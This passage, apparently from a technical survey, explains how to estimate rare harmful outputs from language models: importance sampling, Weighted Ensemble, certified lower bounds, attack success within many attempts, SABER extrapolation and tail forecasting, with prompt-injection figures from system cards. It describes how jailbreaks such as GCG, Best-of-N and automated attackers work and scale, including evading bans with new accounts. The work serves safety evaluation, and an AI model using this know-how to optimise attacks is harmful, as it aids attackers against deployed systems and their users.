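Two of the methods use importance sampling. One treats each position separately and raises the probability of input tokens that, on average, make the target output more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that are effective only together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

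The other two methods estimate the share without searching for an input that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the model's final activations, the list of numbers it computes before choosing a token. It splits these activations into two parts for each of n sampled inputs and treats the parts as independent, so that every first part can be combined with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and its estimate is the fraction of the curve that lies beyond zero.

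Both importance samplers beat the decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search, because estimating can be easy even when searching is hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

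Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same benchmark and questioned the original study's scoring. Wu and Hilton had used a penalty that is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a penalty that stays finite at zero. The importance samplers often found no input that produced the rarest targets, and returned zero. The decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets.

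They also added a version of multi-level splitting that moves through activations instead of text, because text can't be changed in small steps. Its estimates were less biased than the decomposition's but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, the decomposition did better. The original penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so a method can score better by erring on the high side, which may suit a safety audit but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

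The reference values are uncertain too. For a target with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion draws produce about four hits, which gives a relative error of nearly 50%. The activations that activation methods reach may not correspond to any text, so Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certificates. Both studies are also far from measuring a harmful share, because they use inputs that no person would write, outputs of one token, and models with at most four layers. Wu and Hilton suggest having a separate model generate the inputs, which would make them more like rewordings of a request.

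### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

For a fixed prompt, only the answer is random, and the quantity to estimate is the per-prompt success probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common small probabilities are. They sent 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak to five open models. With one greedy answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the answers counted as harmful may be judge errors, which accumulate over repeated tries.

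Estimating such probabilities by direct sampling takes thousands of answers per request, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample answers from an unsafe version of the same model, which they make by shifting its internal activations so that it refuses less often. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

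An answer's weight is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between answers change the weight enormously. If the original model is on average 5% less likely than the unsafe one to choose each token, a 200-token answer has a weight of about 0.00004. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by using the unsafe model to generate only the start of the answer and the original model to generate the rest, so that only the tokens at the start affect the weight. They also mix the two models' token probabilities so that the proposal can still produce any answer the original could. They run a small trial on some of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model, where to switch models and how much to mix the probabilities.

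The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct draws would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 direct answers per request as the reference and left out requests for which none of these answers was harmful. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of accuracy for probabilities far below one in 10,000, yet some published estimates are much smaller, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request.

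When the probability is that small, judge errors can easily outnumber harmful answers. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary refusal in 100,000, the true probability of a flagged answer is at least about one in 100,000. But samples from an unsafe proposal seldom include ordinary refusals, so they will usually miss these errors. The estimate may then be closer to the probability of real harm than to the probability of a flagged answer, which is what it formally estimates, but direct sampling can't confirm this.

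### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues use Weighted Ensemble sampling, a method from molecular simulation, without a proposal model. The original model generates every token, and the evaluator only determines which partial answers to continue. Each partial answer has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At set points, the evaluator sorts the partial answers into groups and copies or drops some of them, so that each group has about the same number. The copies share their group's total weight equally.

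Say there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look like refusals and two look unusual. The evaluator generates 50 continuations from each group. Each continuation from the refusal group has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and each from the unusual group has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five continuations from the unusual group are harmful and none from the refusal group are, the estimated share is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. At that rate, 100 direct draws would produce an average of 0.2 harmful answers.

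The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but poor groups make it very noisy. Ideally, the partial answers in each group would have the same chance of becoming harmful. Liu and colleagues group partial answers by the model's internal activations at first, when there is too little text for the judge's score to be informative, and by the judge's score later.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on a small story-writing model, using a prompt whose continuation was toxic with a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They ran each method 40 times with a budget of 14,336 samples. In the table, the gain is the number of direct draws that one sample replaces. Liu and colleagues report the gain for their own method. The other gains are calculated with the same formula from the spread they report, and the spread for direct sampling is calculated from its variance. Twisted sequential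 Monte Carlo is an earlier method that learns to steer partial answers towards the rare event.

| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 (reference) | 2.94 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
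| Importance sampling from an unsafe model | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |

The best version of Weighted Ensemble roughly halves the number of samples needed. All the other methods in the table did worse than direct sampling, including the unsafe-model approach that had saved a factor of 10 to 20 in its own tests. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Liu and colleagues used a different task and model and ran the approach as a competitor to their own method. But a saving measured on one task may not carry over to another.

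Even for the best version, the standard deviation was larger than the probability itself, so an evaluator can learn little more than the rough order of magnitude from a single run. An evaluator also can't rank the methods by their means, because averaging 40 runs leaves a standard error of 0.3 to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

The methods gave mixed results on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples and five runs per method. For requests about illegal goods, direct sampling had estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 0.25%. Weighted Ensemble estimated 0.31% and importance sampling 0.57%, while the twisted method found no harmful answers. For disinformation, where harmful answers were about ten times as common, Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied between runs by 0.52 percentage points, at least as much as estimates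 from 1,024 direct draws would.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when an evaluator changes the definition of harm after sampling. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for a rare event from 5 to 3 and reused the old samples. The reference probability rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 28.9 × 10⁻⁵. Three of the four Weighted Ensemble versions they report gave estimates within about 2% of the new value, and the fourth was 14% too high. The two methods that steer the model towards the rare event gave estimates about 60% too low. Their samples were concentrated on stories that were toxic under the old definition and included too few of those that only the new definition counts as toxic. The importance sampling example missed a region in the same way, and safety teams revise their definitions of harm often enough for this to matter.

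### Lower bounds that cannot be too high

All these estimates can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a lower bound on the per-prompt success probability that is certain to hold for a given judge. They add up the probabilities of harmful branches in the tree of possible answers, as Kapoor and colleagues do to calculate harmful reachability. Missing a branch can only lower the total, so the bound holds whatever rule of thumb the search uses to decide where to look.

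The rule here favours partial answers that are likely and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful text. When the judge flags a partial answer, the algorithm adds that answer's probability to the bound and stops extending the answer. More computation can only raise the bound, whereas a Clopper-Pearson lower limit falls slightly with each harmless answer and rises sharply with each harmful one.

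With a budget of 1,000 tokens, direct sampling found no harmful answers from Llama 3.2 3B to one prompt at temperature 1.0, giving a Clopper-Pearson interval from zero to 5.2%. The search produced a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. For Phi-4 and a similar prompt, the lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit was at least 26%. The upper limits are this high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 70 answers in the first case and 11 or 12 in the second.

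A positive lower bound proves that the model can produce an answer the judge flags, but the actual probability could be thousands of times higher than the bound. Evaluators can't compare two models by their lower bounds, since the search may have worked better on one of them. To get an upper bound from the same tree, the search would have to cover nearly all the probability, including that of harmless answers. Evaluators still need many direct draws to show that a probability is small.

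The certainty of the bound also depends on the judge never reversing a harmful verdict as the answer continues. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, and Nazeri and colleagues used a list of three terms for these two prompts. A rubric judge that reads the whole answer doesn't meet it, because an answer that begins like a harmful explanation can end as a warning. The bound is therefore easiest to prove with a word list, which is the worst kind of judge at recognising harm.

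### When both layers are rare

Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may be far from the harmful share of its neighbourhood. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings weren't meant to get past safeguards, but they often changed the probability of harmful output by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability was 9 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording and 0.19 for the worst rewording. That rewording alone brings the average over the 25 to at least 0.0076, more than 8,000 times the original probability.

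The rewordings that account for most of the harmful output may be too rare to appear in a sample. If one rewording in 100,000 elicits harmful output with probability 0.2 and every other rewording does so with probability 10⁻⁷, the harmful share is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. An evaluator who draws 1,000 rewordings has a 99% chance of missing all the dangerous ones. Even with the exact probability for each rewording drawn, the evaluator would then report 10⁻⁷, about 21 times too low, because the error comes from which rewordings were drawn.

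In principle, the two kinds of method can work together, because multi-level splitting requires a graded score to find dangerous rewordings, and an estimated success probability can serve as that score. But each score would require hundreds of answers. At 500 answers per score, the splitting example above would take about 250 million answers to estimate a share of one in a million, while direct sampling would reach the same precision with about 18 million. Splitting would take fewer answers for a share of one in a billion, about 400 million compared with about 12 billion for direct sampling.

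## Success within many attempts

An attacker who keeps trying can still get harmful output when only a small share of nearby inputs elicit it. A program can send the same request thousands of times, so evaluators also report success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts yields harmful output.

### One request, then a list of requests

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a request succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

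1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When kp is far below 1, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is almost equal to kp. With p = 0.1%, ten attempts give a 1% chance of success and 100 attempts give 9.5%. The chance then grows more slowly, reaching 63% at 1,000 attempts and 95% at 3,000.

If the attacker draws a new version of the request for each attempt, p is S(x), however much the success rate varies between versions. If the attacker keeps resending one version, p is that version's per-prompt success probability. In the earlier example, where 12 of 1,000 versions always work and the others never do, 100 fresh draws have a 70% chance of at least one success, while 100 repeats of one random version have a 1.2% chance. If every version works 1.2% of the time, both attackers have a 70% chance.

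Requests also differ from each other. For a list of requests, the ASR within k attempts is the average of the formula over the list:

ASR(k) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ].

The average of p determines ASR(1) but not the later values. Suppose the average is 4.7%. If every request has p = 4.7%, attackers succeed on 99% of requests within 100 attempts. If attempts always succeed on 4.7% of requests and never on the rest, the rate stays at 4.7% however many attempts are made. Any other distribution with the same average gives a result between these two, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises more and more slowly as p grows. The easy requests succeed early, so further attempts can raise the rate only by succeeding on the hard ones.

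### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, show how much the spread matters. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the security company Gray Swan took attacks that expert testers had written in a public arena, selected those that worked on several models, and measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The card shows the results in charts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

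The table compares these results with four assumptions about how p varies between scenarios, all with an average of 4.7%. A Beta distribution covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and a smaller α puts more scenarios close to zero.

| Assumed spread of p | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 33.6% | 63% | not reported |
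| Every scenario at 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Beta(1, 20.3) | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| Beta(0.37, 7.5) | 28% | 63% | 84% |
| 63% of scenarios at 7.46%, 37% at zero | 34% | 63% | 63% |

Assuming equal difficulty fits the results badly. For Beta(1, 20.3), the average of (1 − p)ᵏ simplifies to 20.3/(20.3 + k), so the success rate is 10/30.3 (33%) after ten attempts and 100/120.3 (83%) after 100. The first figure matches the observed result, but the second is too high. Lowering α from 1 to 0.37 corrects the second figure but makes the first less accurate. The two-group mixture matches both results.

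The good fit is only illustrative, since the mixture has two adjustable numbers and only three results to match. It doesn't show that attackers can never succeed in 37% of the scenarios. If the success probability in those scenarios were one in 10,000 instead of zero, the rate after 100 attempts would still be about 63%, so a test that stopped there couldn't detect the difference. After 10,000 attempts, the rate would be 86%.

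The attempts also came from a fixed collection of attacks that Gray Swan had selected because they worked on several models. If nothing in the collection works on a scenario, more attempts won't raise the measured success rate for that scenario, even though a new attack might succeed immediately. Some of the flattening between 10 and 100 attempts may therefore be due to the limits of the collection.

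### Attempts and scenarios on later system cards

Anthropic has since switched to a newer benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), which comes from public competitions that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Anthropic reported in July 2026 that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. They succeeded against Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another company, in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts.

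The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports 0.4% and 4.8% for the same Opus 5. By then the benchmark had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, to a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also ran the test with its blocking classifiers on, so an older model answered some of the requests. The earlier 2.0% and the later 4.8% therefore estimate different quantities, and the increase isn't evidence that Opus 5 became weaker.

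Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The card reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. The scenarios varied in difficulty. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases involving control of a computer's screen, 0.3% of coding cases and no cases of ordinary tool use. The reported 0.7% and 1.0% still match what the 0.07% rate would produce if all scenarios were equally difficult. When the single-attempt rate is this low, the rate within 15 attempts is close to 15 times as high under almost any spread of difficulty, so the match gives no information about the spread. The single-attempt rate is also uncertain because it is based on only five successes. Its 95% interval is 0.02% to 0.16% if the runs are treated as independent.

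Anthropic counts successes differently for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through training. Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The card reports both the fraction of all attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The next table gives the results for two versions of Shade. The models reasoned before acting, and Anthropic switched off the extra probes for detecting injected instructions.

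| Model | Earlier Shade: attempts | Earlier Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

If a per-attempt success rate of 0.3% were spread evenly over the 40 scenarios, about 18 of them would have at least one success. For Sonnet 5, only 7 did, so a few scenarios account for most of the successes. The stronger attacker succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario against all three models, although its per-attempt success rate ranged from 19% to 91%. When k is large enough for an attacker to succeed in most scenarios, the number of scenarios with a success no longer distinguishes the models.

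Counting successful attempts can rank models differently from counting scenarios with at least one success. In 14 scenarios where the agent controls a computer's screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and in 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. The successes against Fable 5.1 occurred in two scenarios, while those against Opus 5 all occurred in one, so Fable 5.1 did better by attempts and worse by scenarios. Anthropic treats the difference as noise, which is reasonable with so few successes.

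Most of the coding results for Fable 5.1 come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response in the earlier attacker's run and about 64% in the stronger attacker's run. No attacks succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, 369 in one run and 2,826 in the other. Those requests aren't a random sample, because the classifier selects which ones Fable 5.1 answers, so the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 alone on the full set is unknown.

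In the card for Opus 4.5, safeguards for computer use lowered the single-attempt attack success rate against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. One more successful attack among the 14 scenarios would produce that increase, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards did harm. Together, the results suggest that a defence can make each attempt less likely to succeed and still leave nearly every scenario open to a persistent attacker.

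### One success in 392 answers

Comparisons between attacks have the same problem when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. The earlier comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 is the first part of a case study by Chouldechova and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. They compared it on Llama 2 13B with GCG, which searches for a suffix to add to the request.

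Huang and colleagues tested Generation Exploitation by drawing eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the attack succeeded if the judge then labelled that answer harmful. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search and drew a single answer with the final suffix. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89, and they concluded that it was more effective than GCG.

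If every request had the same chance p of success per answer, a p of 0.56% would be enough to give a 0.89 chance of at least one success in 392 answers. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests with one answer. These figures measure different things and don't show that GCG is the better attack, because its per-answer rate comes after a long search. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, in which GCG succeeds on a request if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps does.

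The second part of the case study, the experiment described earlier with 49 answers per request, separates the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at most temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature and with the other settings that make sampling more varied.

A hypothetical list of requests shows how both can happen. At a low temperature, 20% of requests always succeed and 80% never do, so the success rate is 20% whether the model gives one answer per request or 49. At a higher temperature, the first group succeeds 96% of the time and the second group 1% of the time. The single-answer rate is still 20%, but the rate within 49 answers is 51%. Most of the gain comes from requests that would look safe if each were tested with only one answer.

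Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Each jailbreak got about 50 tries per request, while the baseline was only one answer to the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries too. At temperature 2.0, at least one of 50 answers from Llama 2 7B succeeded for 83% of the 160 plain requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

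This is strong evidence that a single answer is the wrong baseline, but weaker evidence that the jailbreaks add little. The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, and a judge that sometimes flags harmless answers is more likely to do so at least once in 50 answers. Many of the requests were also not very harmful. Of the ten requests in a category meant to break OpenAI's policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. In the original comparison, Llama 2 7B had already answered 31% of the 160 requests on the first try. These problems don't undermine their recommendation that a new attack with k tries should beat k answers to the plain request or, as a harder test, to k randomly altered versions of it.

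Comparing attacks at the same number of tries can still be unfair if one uses more computing per try. Suppose attack A sends a random variation and succeeds 5% of the time, while attack B has a second model rewrite the request and a third score the answer, and succeeds 15% of the time. Each try takes one model call for A and three for B. If all requests are equally difficult, A succeeds on 40% of them after ten tries and B on 80%. With a shared budget of 30 calls, A gets 30 tries and reaches 79%, against B's 80%. A comparison under a shared budget has to count every call, including those used to prepare prompts, so it would include all of GCG's 500 search steps and Generation Exploitation's scoring of 392 answers. The right budget depends on what limits the attacker. Calls to the attacker's own models cost money, while calls to the target may also lead to a ban.

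### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

An evaluator who has collected n answers to each request needs no assumption about the spread for any k up to n. If c of the n answers to a request are harmful, the proportion of possible sets of k answers that contain at least one harmful answer is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this over requests gives an unbiased estimate of ASR(k). Putting c/n into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead gives a result that is too low on average. With one success in 100 answers and k = 50, the correct estimate is 50% and the shortcut gives 39%.

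Beyond n attempts, the evaluator has to extrapolate. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which tries random alterations of a request until one succeeds, reported a regularity that Feng and colleagues restate as

−log ASR(N) ≈ a · N⁻ᵇ.

On a plot with both axes suitably transformed, this relationship is a straight line. Suppose b is 0.3 and the rate after 100 attempts is 37%, so −log ASR is about 1. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves −log ASR, so the predicted rate is about 61% after 1,000 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Feng and colleagues point out that the slope varies widely with the attack, model and judge, so nobody knows it before testing.

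Their own method, SABER, derives a similar law from the spread of p. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across requests and that attempts at each request are independent. Near zero, the height of a Beta curve is proportional to p^(α − 1), so the fraction of requests with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). These are roughly the requests on which N attempts have not yet succeeded. The exact calculation gives, for large N,

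ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The exponent α sets the speed. If α is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unbroken. If α is 0.4, they leave 40%.

Two attacks can change rank as the number of attempts grows if their success rates vary differently across requests. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations had a lower success rate than a rival attack called ADV-LLM after one attempt and a higher one after 15. For example, an attack that always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest stays at 30% however many attempts are made. An attack that works 5% of the time on every request overtakes it at the seventh attempt.

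SABER has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most likely. This uses the counts directly, because treating each observed fraction as the true p would mistake chance for spread.
3. Start from the measured rate after n attempts and extend it with the formula 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α.

In the Opus 4.5 example, the rate is 63% after 100 attempts. With an α of 0.37, the formula gives 1 − 0.37 × 0.1^0.37, or 84%, after 1,000. This matches the Beta distribution in the earlier table but not the two-group mixture, which stays at 63%. The formula can't predict a permanent plateau, because the rate it gives approaches 100% with more attempts for any α above zero.

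SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict results for 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract of the February 2026 version and 1.25 points according to the introduction. Both give 12.04 points for a simpler baseline, so the improvement is large whichever figure is right. However, these tests extrapolate only tenfold, and extrapolating from 100 attempts to a million depends far more on the shape of the distribution near zero.

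Feng and colleagues also checked how many attempts the fit needs. They simulated 159 requests with a true α of 0.4 and β of 4. With 50 attempts per request, the estimates were almost as precise as with 1,000. This is encouraging for the fitting method but doesn't test the Beta assumption, because the simulated requests were drawn from a Beta distribution. They checked that assumption separately on real data and warn that α and β can change with the set of requests.

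### When slow growth turns fast

The slow growth in SABER's law comes entirely from requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, is near zero. If p is at least f for every request, the fraction of requests still unbroken after N attempts can't exceed (1 − f)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. When f is small but above zero, the success rate grows slowly at first, as in SABER's law, and then approaches 100% exponentially.

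Take the Beta(1, 20.3) distribution and suppose that, in addition, every attempt at any request has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The unbroken fraction is then the old one multiplied by 0.999ᴺ:

| Attempts | Unbroken without the floor | Unbroken with a floor of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | about 1 in 11 million |

The two columns are close up to a few hundred attempts. They begin to diverge near 1/f attempts, here 1,000, and differ greatly by 10,000. An evaluator who fitted SABER's law to the first 100 attempts would overestimate how many requests survive a long attack. If some requests really have p = 0, the evaluator would instead underestimate how many survive, because those requests never break.

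Any real list of requests is finite, so it has a smallest p. If that p is above zero, the growth eventually becomes exponential. In a random list of 100 requests from Beta(1, 20.3), the smallest p averages about 0.05%, so the switch from the power law to exponential growth comes at around 2,000 attempts. A power law that fits the list up to that point can still be wrong beyond it. An attack that raises every request's p above a floor would make the switch happen after fewer attempts. This change could be hard to see in the single-attempt success rate, since the floor in the table adds only about 0.1 percentage points to it.

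### Attempts that resemble each other

All the formulas so far assume independent attempts, but automated attackers often repeat themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested it against three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, while the model trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

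The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. A tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it with new wording, and the built-in checks for variety measure only differences in wording. The sample is small, and simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks, though three of the four setups showed the same pattern.

Repeating the same trick lowers the chance of success within k attempts. Suppose one of 20 tricks always works on a given task and the other 19 never do. An attacker who picks a trick at random for each attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. A tool that picks one trick at random and rewords it 100 times has a 5% chance. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 5%, so that rate and the number of attempts are not enough to tell them apart.

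Attackers who learn from failures have the opposite effect, because their later attempts are better than their earlier ones. Both effects can occur in the same test. In the Opus 4.5 card, Shade's success rate in coding environments without extended reasoning was 0.7% with one attempt and 17.5% with 200 attempts to refine the attack. If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally hard, the rate after 200 attempts would have been 75%. Since refinement should help the attacker, the shortfall must come from differences between scenarios, similarity between attempts, or both, and the two published rates aren't enough to tell which.

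A service can also stop an attacker before k attempts. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

p/(p + d − pd).

With p = 1.2% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is about 20%, however many attempts they had planned. Without bans, it would approach 100% as attempts increased. Attackers can open new accounts, each giving them another 20% chance, so the useful measure is success per account, which depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

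### The most dangerous prompt at deployment scale

SABER predicts how many requests a persistent attacker will succeed on. A developer preparing a release may want to know whether any prompt users will send has a high chance of eliciting harmful output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a prompt elicits such output its elicitation probability. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future prompts from a test on far fewer prompts.

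They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel form, for a transformed version of the probability. The forecast works as follows:

1. Draw m test prompts and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
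2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line, so fit a line to the ten points.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

The result is a power law in which −log of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts, n, grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is about 0.01% among 100 prompts and 0.1% among 1,000. The values of −log p are then 9.2 and 6.9, a drop of a quarter. Reducing 6.9 by another quarter gives 5.2 for 10,000 prompts, or a probability of 0.56%. The forecast is 2.1% for 100,000 prompts and 5.4% for a million, although no prompt in the test exceeded 0.1%.

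Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts by having a model without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For two Claude models and the corresponding models without chat training, they used results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000.

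The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

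Most of these probabilities are for one fixed harmful sentence or a keyword in it, because the evaluator can compute them directly from the model's token probabilities. Estimating the chance of any useful harmful answer requires repeated sampling and a judge. The highest probability for any single prompt can also understate the overall risk. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting harmful output, the highest probability is one in a million, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 9.5%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this aggregate risk separately, as 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all prompts, where p is each prompt's probability of eliciting harmful output.

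The forecast can be wrong even if the probabilities are exact. The whole line is fitted to ten points, so one unusual test prompt can shift it considerably, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The method also requires the test prompts and the later prompts to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who learns from refusals, or copies a prompt that worked for someone else, draws from a different distribution, so the fitted line gives no limit on what that attacker can achieve.

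## What the share says about the nearest harmful input

An adaptive attacker needs only one input that works, so a defender wants to know how far away the nearest one is. A theorem from work on image classifiers partly answers this for random noise on pictures. In that work, a failure is a wrong label on an altered picture.

### From a noisy picture to the nearest failure

Take a picture made of n numbers and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each. Let μ be the share of the noisy pictures that the classifier labels wrongly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply a classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If μ is below one half, the median straight-line distance from a noisy picture to the nearest failure is at most

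−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. The bound holds for every classifier, however its failures are arranged.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 numbers, so typical noise has a length of σ√n, or about 388σ. If 1% of noisy pictures fail, the bound is 2.33σ, so at least half of the noisy pictures are within 2.33σ of a failure. That distance is less than a hundredth of the length of the noise. If one in a million fails, the bound is 4.75σ.

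The bound is exact when the failures fill everything beyond a flat boundary, the arrangement that puts them farthest from the median noisy picture for a given share. The noise is long because it adds up over 150,528 directions, but its standard deviation in any single direction, including the one towards the boundary, is only σ. So 1% of draws land beyond a boundary 2.33σ away, and one in a million land beyond a boundary 4.75σ away. Each further σ shrinks the tail of the normal curve by a larger factor, so cutting the share ten-thousandfold only doubles the bound. Raising the bound to 10σ would require cutting the share to about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

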